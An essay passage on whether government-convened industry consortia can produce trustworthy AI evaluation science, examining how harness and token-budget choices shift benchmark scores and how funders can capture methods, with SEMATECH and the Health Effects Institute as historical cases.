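# Can Government-Convened Industry Consortia Produce Trustworthy AI Evaluation Science?

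## Why AI evaluation needs the companies, and how their involvement can distort it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do, and the rules for interpreting the result. Developers use evaluations to compare models and decide whether a new one is safe to release. Governments use them to learn whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a power company's network. The methods are still new, and since 2023 governments have tried to improve them partly by bringing developers together. The main US attempt is the NIST AI Consortium, a membership organization under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

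Chipmakers, carmakers, drug companies and cigarette manufacturers have all worked with governments on shared research or tests. Some of the results earned wide trust, and others misled the public for decades. Much the same difficulty arises each time, because the firms that know the most about the product also sell it.

### How a score depends on the set-up

A typical evaluation starts with a set of tasks whose answers a program or a grader can check. The tester connects the model to software, called a scaffold or harness, that delivers the prompts (the written instructions), gives the model tools such as a web browser, and controls what it keeps in memory. The tester also decides how much text the model may read and write, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as a pass. The score is the share of tasks the model passes.

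Each of these choices has several reasonable answers, which can lead to very different scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models with its own staff, tried repeated attempts and larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample held only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many disciplines, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, a far larger budget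 added almost nothing. Letting a model submit further answers raised scores by between 6 and 17 points on all five benchmarks where the team analysed this. Because the gains vary so much, no single correction factor can convert a score from a test with a small budget and one attempt into the score the model would get with more tokens and attempts.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure counts crashed runs as failures, and the gap doubled to 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. One scaffold also came with a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger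 models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from a structured one.

ARC Prize, which builds reasoning tests, reports a starker case in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the same OpenAI model through its puzzle games with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the other, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

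Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark scores are inferences, although people often present them as direct measurements. Taking 62.7% as the model's ability assumes that a capable player should manage with its own notes, while taking 99.9% assumes that the developer's memory features are part of the model. ARC Prize regards these as two separate questions and now reports both scores. The field has few settled rules for such choices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

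### What outsiders need, and what developers stand to gain

An outside tester first needs access to the model. UK AISI could include Claude Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity tests because Anthropic supplied a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Researchers without such an arrangement tend to lag behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, examines the gap between what those papers report and what models can do with better prompting and tools. It lists publication timing, reporting practices and access to the developers' paid interfaces as possible influences on that gap.

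Developers also know things about their models that a careful outsider can miss. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how company staff investigated a poor result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A tester unaware of this might have concluded that the model was bad at learning.

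Evaluation also needs the companies to adopt shared methods. Developers test their own models before release and publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers the company's own evaluations for "High" and "Critical" capability levels in areas such as biology. If every company uses a private method, nobody can compare the results. NIST's draft guidance is voluntary, so it will help only if developers adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt a method they helped develop.

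All of this gives developers a say in how others measure them, and they have a stake in the results. The OpenAI post ends by recommending that people who compare models rely on tests with OpenAI's preferred settings. That may be good advice, since customers use the product that way, but those settings also raise OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph. Others, including The Next Web in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, had to explain to a general audience where the number came from.

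In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a developer benefits from a low score if a high one would delay a release or force it to add costly safeguards. It can therefore use a generous test set-up for its marketing material and a restrictive one for its safety report, and give plausible reasons for both.

### Consortia, shared measurement and capture

A consortium is a standing group of organisations, usually including competitors, that share research under agreed rules. The convener is the government body that sets up the consortium, admits its members and writes the terms. Members mostly share precompetitive research, which rivals are willing to pool because none expects to win customers by keeping it private.

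Measurement looks like a natural candidate for precompetitive work. Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with units, error estimates, agreement between laboratories, and reference materials (samples with properties known well enough to check a method against). NIST has begun to apply it to AI. In report AI 800-3, its researchers used data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a different statistical technique often gives more precise error estimates than current practice. A company is unlikely to win customers by keeping such a technique secret. But the choice of test set-up can determine whose model looks dangerous, and when it does, the work is no longer precompetitive, even if the membership agreement describes it that way.

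A body that should serve the public is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it studies, or of a government that controls it. Capture can affect which questions the body asks (agenda capture), how it measures the answers (method capture) and which results it releases (publication capture). In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), reviewers of drug research name similar routes, which are the framing of questions (agenda), the design, conduct and analysis of studies (method), and selective reporting and "spin" (publication).

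Some capture is simply the concealment of evidence. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, 2026) uses internal company documents to describe how DuPont and 3M withheld studies of the harm from PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, for more than 20 years. Method capture in a consortium may leave no such documents, because every step can be defensible.

Suppose a consortium of AI developers has to pick a standard test of whether a model can break into a computer network without human help. Every figure in this example is invented. The members have already agreed that a score of 40% or more marks a model as dangerous. A working group tries three set-ups on the same model:

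| Set-up | Argument for it | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | Cheap, and any laboratory can repeat it | 12% |
| One attempt, with a command line and web search | Close to ordinary use | 31% |
| The same tools, five attempts, one success is enough | Close to what a patient attacker would do | 48% |

The members vote for the cheap test with no tools, and the consortium reports that the model is below the danger threshold.

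Nobody falsified the 12% score, and an auditor who reran the test would get about the same result. But the five-attempt test would have produced the opposite finding, and a real attacker has no reason to stop after one attempt or to avoid using tools. The members may have voted in good faith, since low cost and repeatability are real advantages in a test.

The jump from 31% to 48% comes entirely from the extra attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* were 0.31 for every task, two attempts would give 52%. The invented model reaches only 48% in five because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others never. A threshold of 40% therefore means little until someone states the number of attempts, and a consortium that fixes the threshold before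 the set-up leaves the important decision until last.

The vote is an example of method capture. Leaving network intrusion off the consortium's list of topics would have been agenda capture, and running all three tests but releasing only the 12% result would have been publication capture.

### What drug trials reveal about sponsors

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a sponsor's interest shows up in results, because trial authors usually declare who paid. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses health research. They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies with other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

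Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The evidence on harms was inconclusive because it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

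The most important point for AI is that a checklist of good practice would have missed the bias. The reviewers found that sponsored trials looked like the others on most standard checks of trial quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored trials looked better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who got which drug.

The review has limits. Cochrane rates the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Nineteen papers had data on the size of drug effects, but the reviewers could not pool the data. Confounding is a bigger problem, because companies may sponsor trials of better drugs or compare their drugs with weaker ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that they do both.

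Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, alone, and in one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Publication bias explained most of the difference, because trials with good results for the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The difference shrank after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

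Later work that Lundh co-authored with a different team had more mixed results. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) used studies that compared similar trials within the same meta-analysis. Across 2,725 trials, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. When they separated the studies by aim, commercial funding as such still had no clear effect, but trials at high risk of direct influence by the funder exaggerated benefits by 12% on average (between 3% and 21%). They had planned this comparison in advance, but they call for the result to be confirmed. An overlapping team is working on a larger project and has so far reported only a preliminary estimate of about 10% exaggeration with commercial funding, based on roughly a fifth of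 its data (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*).

I would not carry any of these percentages over to AI.

### Six questions to ask of a consortium

If the 2023 result holds up, a funder's control over the work does more damage than the money itself. Disclosure is then a weak remedy, and Chartres and colleagues say as much: declaring a conflict of interest does not undo its effects. It is more useful to find out who holds which power. The Health Effects Institute, which a US regulator and the car industry fund jointly to study air pollution, divides those powers on purpose, as its president Daniel Greenbaum explained in National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). Six questions bring out how any such body divides them:

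1. Who pays? A funder with no formal control can still threaten to leave.
2. Who chooses the questions? A body can do impeccable work on topics that trouble nobody.
3. Who measures? When developers run the tests themselves, outsiders have to trust both the set-up and its execution.
4. Who reviews the work before it comes out, and do the reviewers depend on anyone with a stake in the result?
5. Who can block publication? In Oostrom's drug trials, most of the bias came in at this stage. A right to delay can serve nearly as well as a veto if the model under test will be obsolete in months.
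6. Has the body published results that hurt its funders? The other answers can come from a charter or a contract, but this one has to come from the record. A clean record of harmless findings is ambiguous, since the products may have been fine or the body may be too new to have faced a hard case.

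## SEMATECH: rival chipmakers share manufacturing research

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, is the best-known American research consortium and the model for calls for a "SEMATECH for AI". Fourteen US chipmakers founded it in 1987, when they were losing their market to Japan. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalls that Japanese factories produced two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, as American factories with the same equipment. The Defense Department was worried because its weapons depended on advanced chips. A Pentagon task force compared 25 chip products and processes and found that Japanese companies led in 12 and American companies in five, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting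 Office.

Many people credited Japan's rise to a state-backed chip consortium of the 1970s. American firms could not easily copy it, because fear of antitrust law kept them from discussing their work except at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk by partially exempting registered research consortia. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that companies had registered more than 575 consortia by the end of 1995.

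SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to pay up to half of it, and in 1988 the department handed supervision to its research agency, DARPA. The federal government planned to fund SEMATECH for five years but continued until 1996, spending about $850 million in all by Moore's count. The members owned roughly 80% of US chipmaking capacity. Foreign-owned companies could not join, even if they had US factories.

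### A government partner without a vote

The member companies ran the consortium through their representatives on the board and on the technical committees that set research priorities, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. DARPA's programme manager sat on the board without a vote. The companies that supplied the chipmakers with machines and materials shared one voting seat, although their association had 138 members, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

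Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. The department paid through grants, which did not tie SEMATECH to fixed technical targets as a procurement contract would have. SEMATECH had to write a yearly operating plan in consultation with the department and a new advisory council of business leaders and officials. But by November 1989 the council had never met, because the department had not sent the president the names of its industry members. DARPA still had some leverage because it controlled the release of funds. Before releasing money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to write a more detailed plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on research done outside the consortium.

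Congress also monitored SEMATECH's accounts. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse audited them every year, and GAO was legally required to review the audit. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992) judged the audit reliable but noted that SEMATECH had not disclosed payments to its former chief operating officer after he left, although GAO had suggested doing so. GAO also reported on the consortium's technical progress, but much of its information came from SEMATECH and its members.

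More than half of the technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, usually for about two years. In September 1989 each company had between 3 and 27 people there, roughly in line with its dues. The engineers learned what the consortium had found and took it back to their companies. At first, some companies ordered their engineers to share nothing. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, recalls in a National Academies account that one engineer's company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Other engineers arrived with pet projects from their companies. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council with open rules for awarding contracts, so that managers could not simply compete to steer the money.

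### What membership cost

Each member paid 1% of its annual chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the budget's $100 million private half, or $15 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, note that this schedule burdened small firms most. The three companies below are invented, and the last column assumes each spends 12.3% of sales on research, the figure Irwin and Klenow give for US chipmakers in 1989.

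| Invented company | Chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues | Dues as share of sales | Dues as share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | $0.2 million | $1 million (minimum) | 5% | 41% |
| Middling | $600 million | $6 million | $6 million | 1% | 8% |
| Large | $4 billion | $40 million | $15 million (maximum) | 0.4% | 3% |

The minimum raised the rate for any company with sales below $100 million, and the cap lowered it for any company above $1.5 billion. SEMATECH had a minimum because companies that could choose what to pay would all be tempted to pay nothing and rely on the others' contributions. For the same reason, members had to commit for the first four years and give two years' notice before leaving.

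The price kept small companies out. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined, and most gave the $1 million minimum as the main reason. The ten companies had generally received little or no benefit from the research, though five of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the US industry at least moderately. A small firm that did join would probably have had little influence on the research agenda, while the largest companies had the most influence and paid the lowest rate.

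### Testing machines and comparing factories

Much of SEMATECH's work was measurement. Ham and colleagues count more than a hundred steps in making a chip, and about 40 types of equipment in an average 1997 factory, with each machine costing from $100,000 to $7 million. A machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment can ruin chips that nobody will test until the end of the line. Before buying a machine, a chipmaker needs to know how often it breaks down and how many good wafers it will produce. Without a common method, 14 companies might test the same machine in 14 ways, and its maker would have to satisfy all of them.

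SEMATECH set aside a third of its clean room, the dust-free area where chips are made, for developing and testing new equipment. Engineers from the chipmakers and the equipment companies worked there together. They originally planned to test each new machine in a complete production line, but switched to testing machines one at a time and simulating the rest of the line by computer. According to CSIS, this gave equally accurate results 25% faster.

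GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) lists, among the results members valued most, a standard method for checking a machine against its specifications and a standard model of its "cost of ownership". That model adds running costs, downtime and spoiled wafers to the purchase price, so a machine with a lower price can cost more overall. Members had no reason to want results that overstated a machine's quality, since they would have to use it themselves.

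SEMATECH's members also compared their factories, a practice they called blind benchmarking. Each company submitted about 50 measures of its performance, and SEMATECH circulated the results without names, so a company could recognise only its own figures. One member discovered that it was paying more for electricity than all the others and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. Others found that they lagged behind competitors they had thought they were matching. Members had little reason to inflate their figures, because doing so would have spoiled the comparison they were paying for and they had no outside audience to impress. Anonymity made members willing to take part, but it also prevented customers and the public from learning which factories were the worst.

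Some of the measurement work did reach the public. With NIST, SEMATECH produced a free online handbook of statistical methods for engineers, which explains, among other things, how to separate instrument error from real variation in the product. SEMATECH also published a common specification for factory software and trained suppliers to use it. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022), a paper led by NIST staff, presents SEMATECH as an example for makers of ultraviolet disinfection equipment. Hospitals struggle to choose between these devices because few standard tests exist.

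American factories improved. In 1986, an average of 60% of the chips on a US wafer passed the last electrical test before cutting, compared with 75% in Japan. By 1991, the averages were 84% in the US and 93% in Japan. VLSI Research, the market research company that compiled the figures, credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap.

### The first plan fails, and so does GCA

SEMATECH had started with a more ambitious plan. It would spend over 80% of its budget inside its own facility, where members would work together on better ways of making chips. IBM and AT&T each contributed a memory-chip design for the production lines. The plan went badly. Moore says this was because members disagreed about what they were supposed to gain and could learn little about manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Ham and colleagues say the companies also did not want to share the production methods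 that gave them an edge over one another. This made the research competitive, though it had looked precompetitive in the founding documents.

In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate the suppliers might not survive. SEMATECH shifted its spending towards helping suppliers improve their machines, and by 1991 about 48% of the budget supported research outside the consortium. DARPA had some misgivings about losing longer-term research but could not block the change. The new focus suited most members because they all bought equipment and could share the cost of better machines without revealing how they used them.

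LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992 and Harris followed a year later, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose in order to give money to equipment companies. Equipment makers and non-members objected to an early rule that barred suppliers from selling machines developed with SEMATECH's help to anyone outside the consortium for a year. SEMATECH dropped that rule in 1991, though members kept the right to order first.

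The new strategy led to SEMATECH's most expensive failure. GCA made steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. Japanese companies had more than 80% of the world market by 1991, and SEMATECH invested $75 million to help GCA catch up. GCA shut down even though GAO had reported in July 1992 that its new steppers had closed the technical gap, that Digital Equipment would install them in a new factory, and that they might be taking sales from Japanese machines in Korea. CSIS calls the investment perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

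GAO had based its 1992 report mainly on written answers from SEMATECH, its members and the Defense Department. SEMATECH was both funding the stepper and helping to judge it, so it was no longer a neutral tester. The technical claims may still have been true, since a good machine can fail commercially when customers already rely on a competitor's. But customers also judged the stepper by deciding whether to buy it, and SEMATECH could not delay or rewrite that judgment.

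### What the evaluations found

American chipmakers regained market share in the years after SEMATECH began, and its supporters often give it part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow point to other possible causes: a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips towards microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Researchers have therefore tried to answer narrower questions.

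In 1992, GAO asked the members what they had received for their contributions. Six said they were at least breaking even, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had first reached that point in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic had received less than they expected. Three others gave examples of benefits but no overall answer, and Micron did not reply.

Albert Link and William Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, note that few detailed case studies of such returns existed. With David Teece, they calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang (2003) explain in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members had never tracked the value of what they received, so Link, Finan and Teece surveyed them for estimates and entered a zero wherever a company would not guess. The result probably understates the members'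 gains, and it leaves out gains to anyone else.

Irwin and Klenow instead used company accounts to examine whether SEMATECH led members to do research they would otherwise have skipped, or just spared them from repeating one another's work. If 14 companies each planned to spend $1 million on the same experiment, they could run it once, save $13 million and learn just as much. In that case, total research spending should fall, and Irwin and Klenow argued that the companies would have enough reason to cooperate without a subsidy.

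Their sample covered 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. They compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, controlling for each firm's age, earlier spending and permanent characteristics, and for conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. They applied a typical figure of 1.4 points to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and estimated a saving of about $300 million a year. Profits also seemed to rise, but the results for investment and productivity were too imprecise to interpret.

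To illustrate their model, suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches the total. SEMATECH then does research worth 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of that research replaces *θ* dollars of a member's own, the member's total research spending, including dues, changes by 1 − 28*θ* percent of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales implies a *θ* of about 0.09, meaning each SEMATECH dollar replaces about nine cents of in-house research at each company. This estimate is rough because the real members were not equal and the largest paid less than 1%.

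Flamm and Wang found serious problems in this study. Of the 71 firms, 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. The published tables swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. Even with the labels corrected, one estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the other numbers, even though they had some of the original data and used the same software.

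They also rejected the argument about subsidies. In an invented example, two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can start a $20 million project of their own, which would earn $40 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $40 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and both go ahead. Sharing raises their total research spending from nothing to $70 million. A fall in spending across the industry therefore doesn't establish what kind of research SEMATECH did, or whether it deserved public money.

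Flamm and Wang then redid the analysis using the original data but only the firms that made or designed integrated circuits. When they gave larger firms more weight, they found a long-run fall in members' research spending of about 2% of sales. Adding 46 firms and extending the data to 1998 made the estimates less certain. When they allowed SEMATECH's effect to change over time and corrected for a known statistical bias in this kind of model, none of its estimated effects was statistically significant. Research spending generally seemed to rise among equipment suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH, but Flamm and Wang could not rule out no effect. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that their model did not fit the industry well.

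In a doctoral dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan measured how the stock market reacted when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly in members that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements had little effect on the shares of members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Horrigan also found some evidence of gains for companies outside the consortium. Investors apparently thought that much of the benefit would go to chip users.

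The most persuasive evidence that SEMATECH was worthwhile is that its members paid more after federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996 than they had before. They later admitted foreign companies and reorganised as International SEMATECH. The one finding Flamm and Wang regard as certain is that a substantial share of the members must have thought the work worth its price. However, this reflects only the companies that stayed, because dissatisfied ones had already left. Moore also counted the failure to attract new American members among the consortium's disappointments.

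### Buyers measuring what they buy

On paper, SEMATECH was highly vulnerable to capture by its members. They paid at least half the cost, chose the research, supplied most of the people who did it and had first use of the results. The government partner had no vote, and its auditor often had to rely on what the members said. A cigarette company or an AI developer would welcome the same terms for a body that tested its products.

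SEMATECH mostly tested other companies' products. Its members were customers for those products, so an inaccurate measurement could leave them with a multimillion-dollar machine that did not work properly. The equipment makers had a reason to prefer an easy test, but they had only one vote on the board. Members measured their own factories privately to find out where they were wasting money, and nothing SEMATECH discovered could have stopped them from selling their chips.

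SEMATECH is a poor precedent for asking AI developers to test their own models for dangerous abilities, because the developers would be in the position of the equipment makers, not of the chipmakers who tested the equipment as customers. SEMATECH never faced a finding that would have kept its members' own products off the market, so its record cannot show whether they would have published one. A closer counterpart in AI would be a consortium of hospitals, banks and other large customers that tested models before buying them, in which the developers took part but held only one of the votes.

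## The Health Effects Institute: a regulator and carmakers fund air pollution science

SEMATECH's members mostly paid for tests of other companies' machines. The carmakers that help fund the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, are paying for research into whether exhaust from their own vehicles makes people ill. The other main funder is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates that exhaust. Both have a stake in the results. Evidence that a pollutant is more harmful than people thought can lead to limits that cost carmakers a lot of money, and evidence that it is less harmful can undermine rules the EPA has already defended.

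### Two sides that distrusted each other's research

In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission limits and the science behind them. Carbon monoxide was especially contentious. The 1971 standard was based on a study suggesting that low levels of the gas affect the central nervous system, and GAO's *Status of EPA's Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1984) describes later doubts about the study's reliability. Two other federal agencies investigated research by a Veterans Administration physician, and GAO also examined how they had passed their findings to the EPA.

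In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA's administrator to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and to require carmakers to show that their products posed no such threat. Terry Keating, an EPA scientist, recounts this history in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) and points out that the law put a heavy burden on the companies but did little for the EPA, which did not trust the industry's research. Daniel Greenbaum, the institute's president for many years, called the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022).

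Charles Powers, a vice president at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA office responsible for vehicles, were on opposite sides of the dispute, but both pushed for an alternative. They persuaded the heads of the big car companies and the EPA's leadership to jointly fund an independent research body, which opened in 1980. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs also joined the board. Keating thinks these appointments gave the institute credibility before it had produced any science.

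### How the design divides the work

The EPA and the industry each contributed about $3 million a year. The equal split makes it hard for either side to claim that the other bought a result. It also gives each side leverage, since the institute would lose half its core budget if either withdrew.

The EPA administrator and the industry sponsors must both accept the members of the board, and no board member may work for a current sponsor. The board then appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. To get a friendly reviewer, a carmaker would first need a friendly board member whom the EPA would accept, and the EPA would need one whom the industry sponsors would accept.

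Committee members may not work for a sponsor either, and they must not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, according to *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum* (2012), a statement to Congress. Scientists who have received research money from the industry or the EPA can still serve. Greenbaum argued that banning them would exclude some of the best experts, and that only a real and current conflict of interest should disqualify someone.

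A typical study goes through six stages:

1. The institute asks its sponsors what they need to know. It also consults other scientists and environmental groups, and then writes a five-year research plan.
2. The research committee calls for proposals. Outside experts assess them, the committee chooses, and the board approves the choice after checking how the committee made it.
3. The institute signs a contract with the researchers. This gives it more control than an ordinary grant would: it can define the scope of the work, make separate groups collaborate and send in auditors to check the quality of the data.
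4. The researchers write a report on every analysis they carried out, including those that found no effect. They may also publish in scientific journals, before or after the institute's review, without its input.
5. A separate review committee examines the report with the help of outside reviewers and at least two biostatisticians. The contract entitles the institute to see all the underlying data.
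6. The institute publishes the report together with the review committee's commentary, free of charge.

Separating the two committees addresses a non-financial conflict of interest. People who have picked a study and supervised it for years want it to be good. The reviewers had no part in choosing it, so they can call it weak without admitting a mistake of their own.

The commentary also solves the problem that a reviewer who can insist on changes can water down a finding. The researchers present their conclusions, the committee sets out its disagreements next to them, and readers can judge for themselves. Publication capture would be difficult under these rules, because the sponsors do not see the results for approval and the researchers can submit to a journal on their own.

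The institute also refuses to take positions on policy. Its board worried that if it backed a particular limit, people would read its later studies as attempts to justify that limit. Greenbaum told the National Academies workshop in 2022 that when a regulator or a company quotes only the convenient part of a study's conclusions, the institute writes to them to clarify what it found. It came close to taking a position in February 2024, when the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles and the institute published a notice headlined "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard to improve public health". The headline describes the evidence, but a carmaker opposed to the new limit could easily have read it as an endorsement.

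### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known work was a check on other people's research. In 1993 a Harvard team published a study of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can travel deep into the lungs. The team had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences between people, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A 1995 study of a much larger group, recruited by the American Cancer Society, found that the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

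The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Opponents demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how Douglas Dockery, who ran the Six Cities study, went to testify before Congress that January and met protesters in white lab coats carrying signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" The protesters worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group.

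The EPA, the industry and Congress all wanted an independent reanalysis. Non-governmental organisations also called for one, according to Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I*. The institute provided a way round the confidentiality problem. The original researchers gave an outside team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski full access to their data, and the participants' identities stayed private. An expert panel appointed by the board oversaw the work, and a separate group of experts reviewed it.

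Krewski's team began by auditing a sample of the original data for errors and recalculating the published results. It got a mortality ratio of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17.

This showed that the original researchers had calculated their results correctly, but they might still have chosen a statistical model that happened to produce a large effect. So in the second part, which the Health Effects Institute describes as a sensitivity analysis, the team tried other models and accounted for more factors, including climate, social conditions and other pollutants. The main results largely held up. But the team also found that the risk associated with pollution was lower among people with more education. Sulphur dioxide was associated with mortality too, which makes it harder to say how much of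 the harm comes from the particles alone.

The team published its conclusions in the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). The industry had been paying half of the institute's core budget and had helped request the reanalysis, yet the outcome strengthened the case for rules that would cost the industry money. SEMATECH provides no comparable example of a consortium publishing results that hurt its funders.

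Some opponents remained unconvinced. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), a paper on the website of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, dismissed ratios of 1.26 and 1.17 as weak associations. The Fox News opinion column *The EPA's Secret Science* attacked the data, complaining that the American Cancer Society had used 70,000 volunteers to question their own friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers.

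The column is right that a reanalysis has limits. An auditor can compare a data file with the original questionnaires but can't find out whether someone told the truth about smoking. A new model also can't fully correct for a difference between cities that nobody recorded. Addressing those objections requires studying different people with different methods, as much of the institute's later research on particles did.

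### The 2002 software error

Problems soon emerged with one of those other methods. In 1996 the institute had begun funding *The National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study*, led by Jonathan Samet at Johns Hopkins University. His team used daily records from the 90 largest US cities to see whether more people died when pollution rose. It measured PM10, which includes all particles less than 10 micrometres across.

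Comparing a city with itself from day to day avoids many of the problems of comparing different cities, because factors such as the share of residents who smoke hardly change from one day to the next. But the seasons, the weather and flu outbreaks affect deaths, and some of them also vary with pollution. The researchers therefore used a generalised additive model, which represents these influences as smooth curves and estimates the effect of pollution at the same time.

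Their software, S-Plus, fitted this model in rounds, estimating each part in turn while holding the others fixed. It stopped when the estimates changed by less than a set threshold from one round to the next, and the default threshold was too large for this kind of study.

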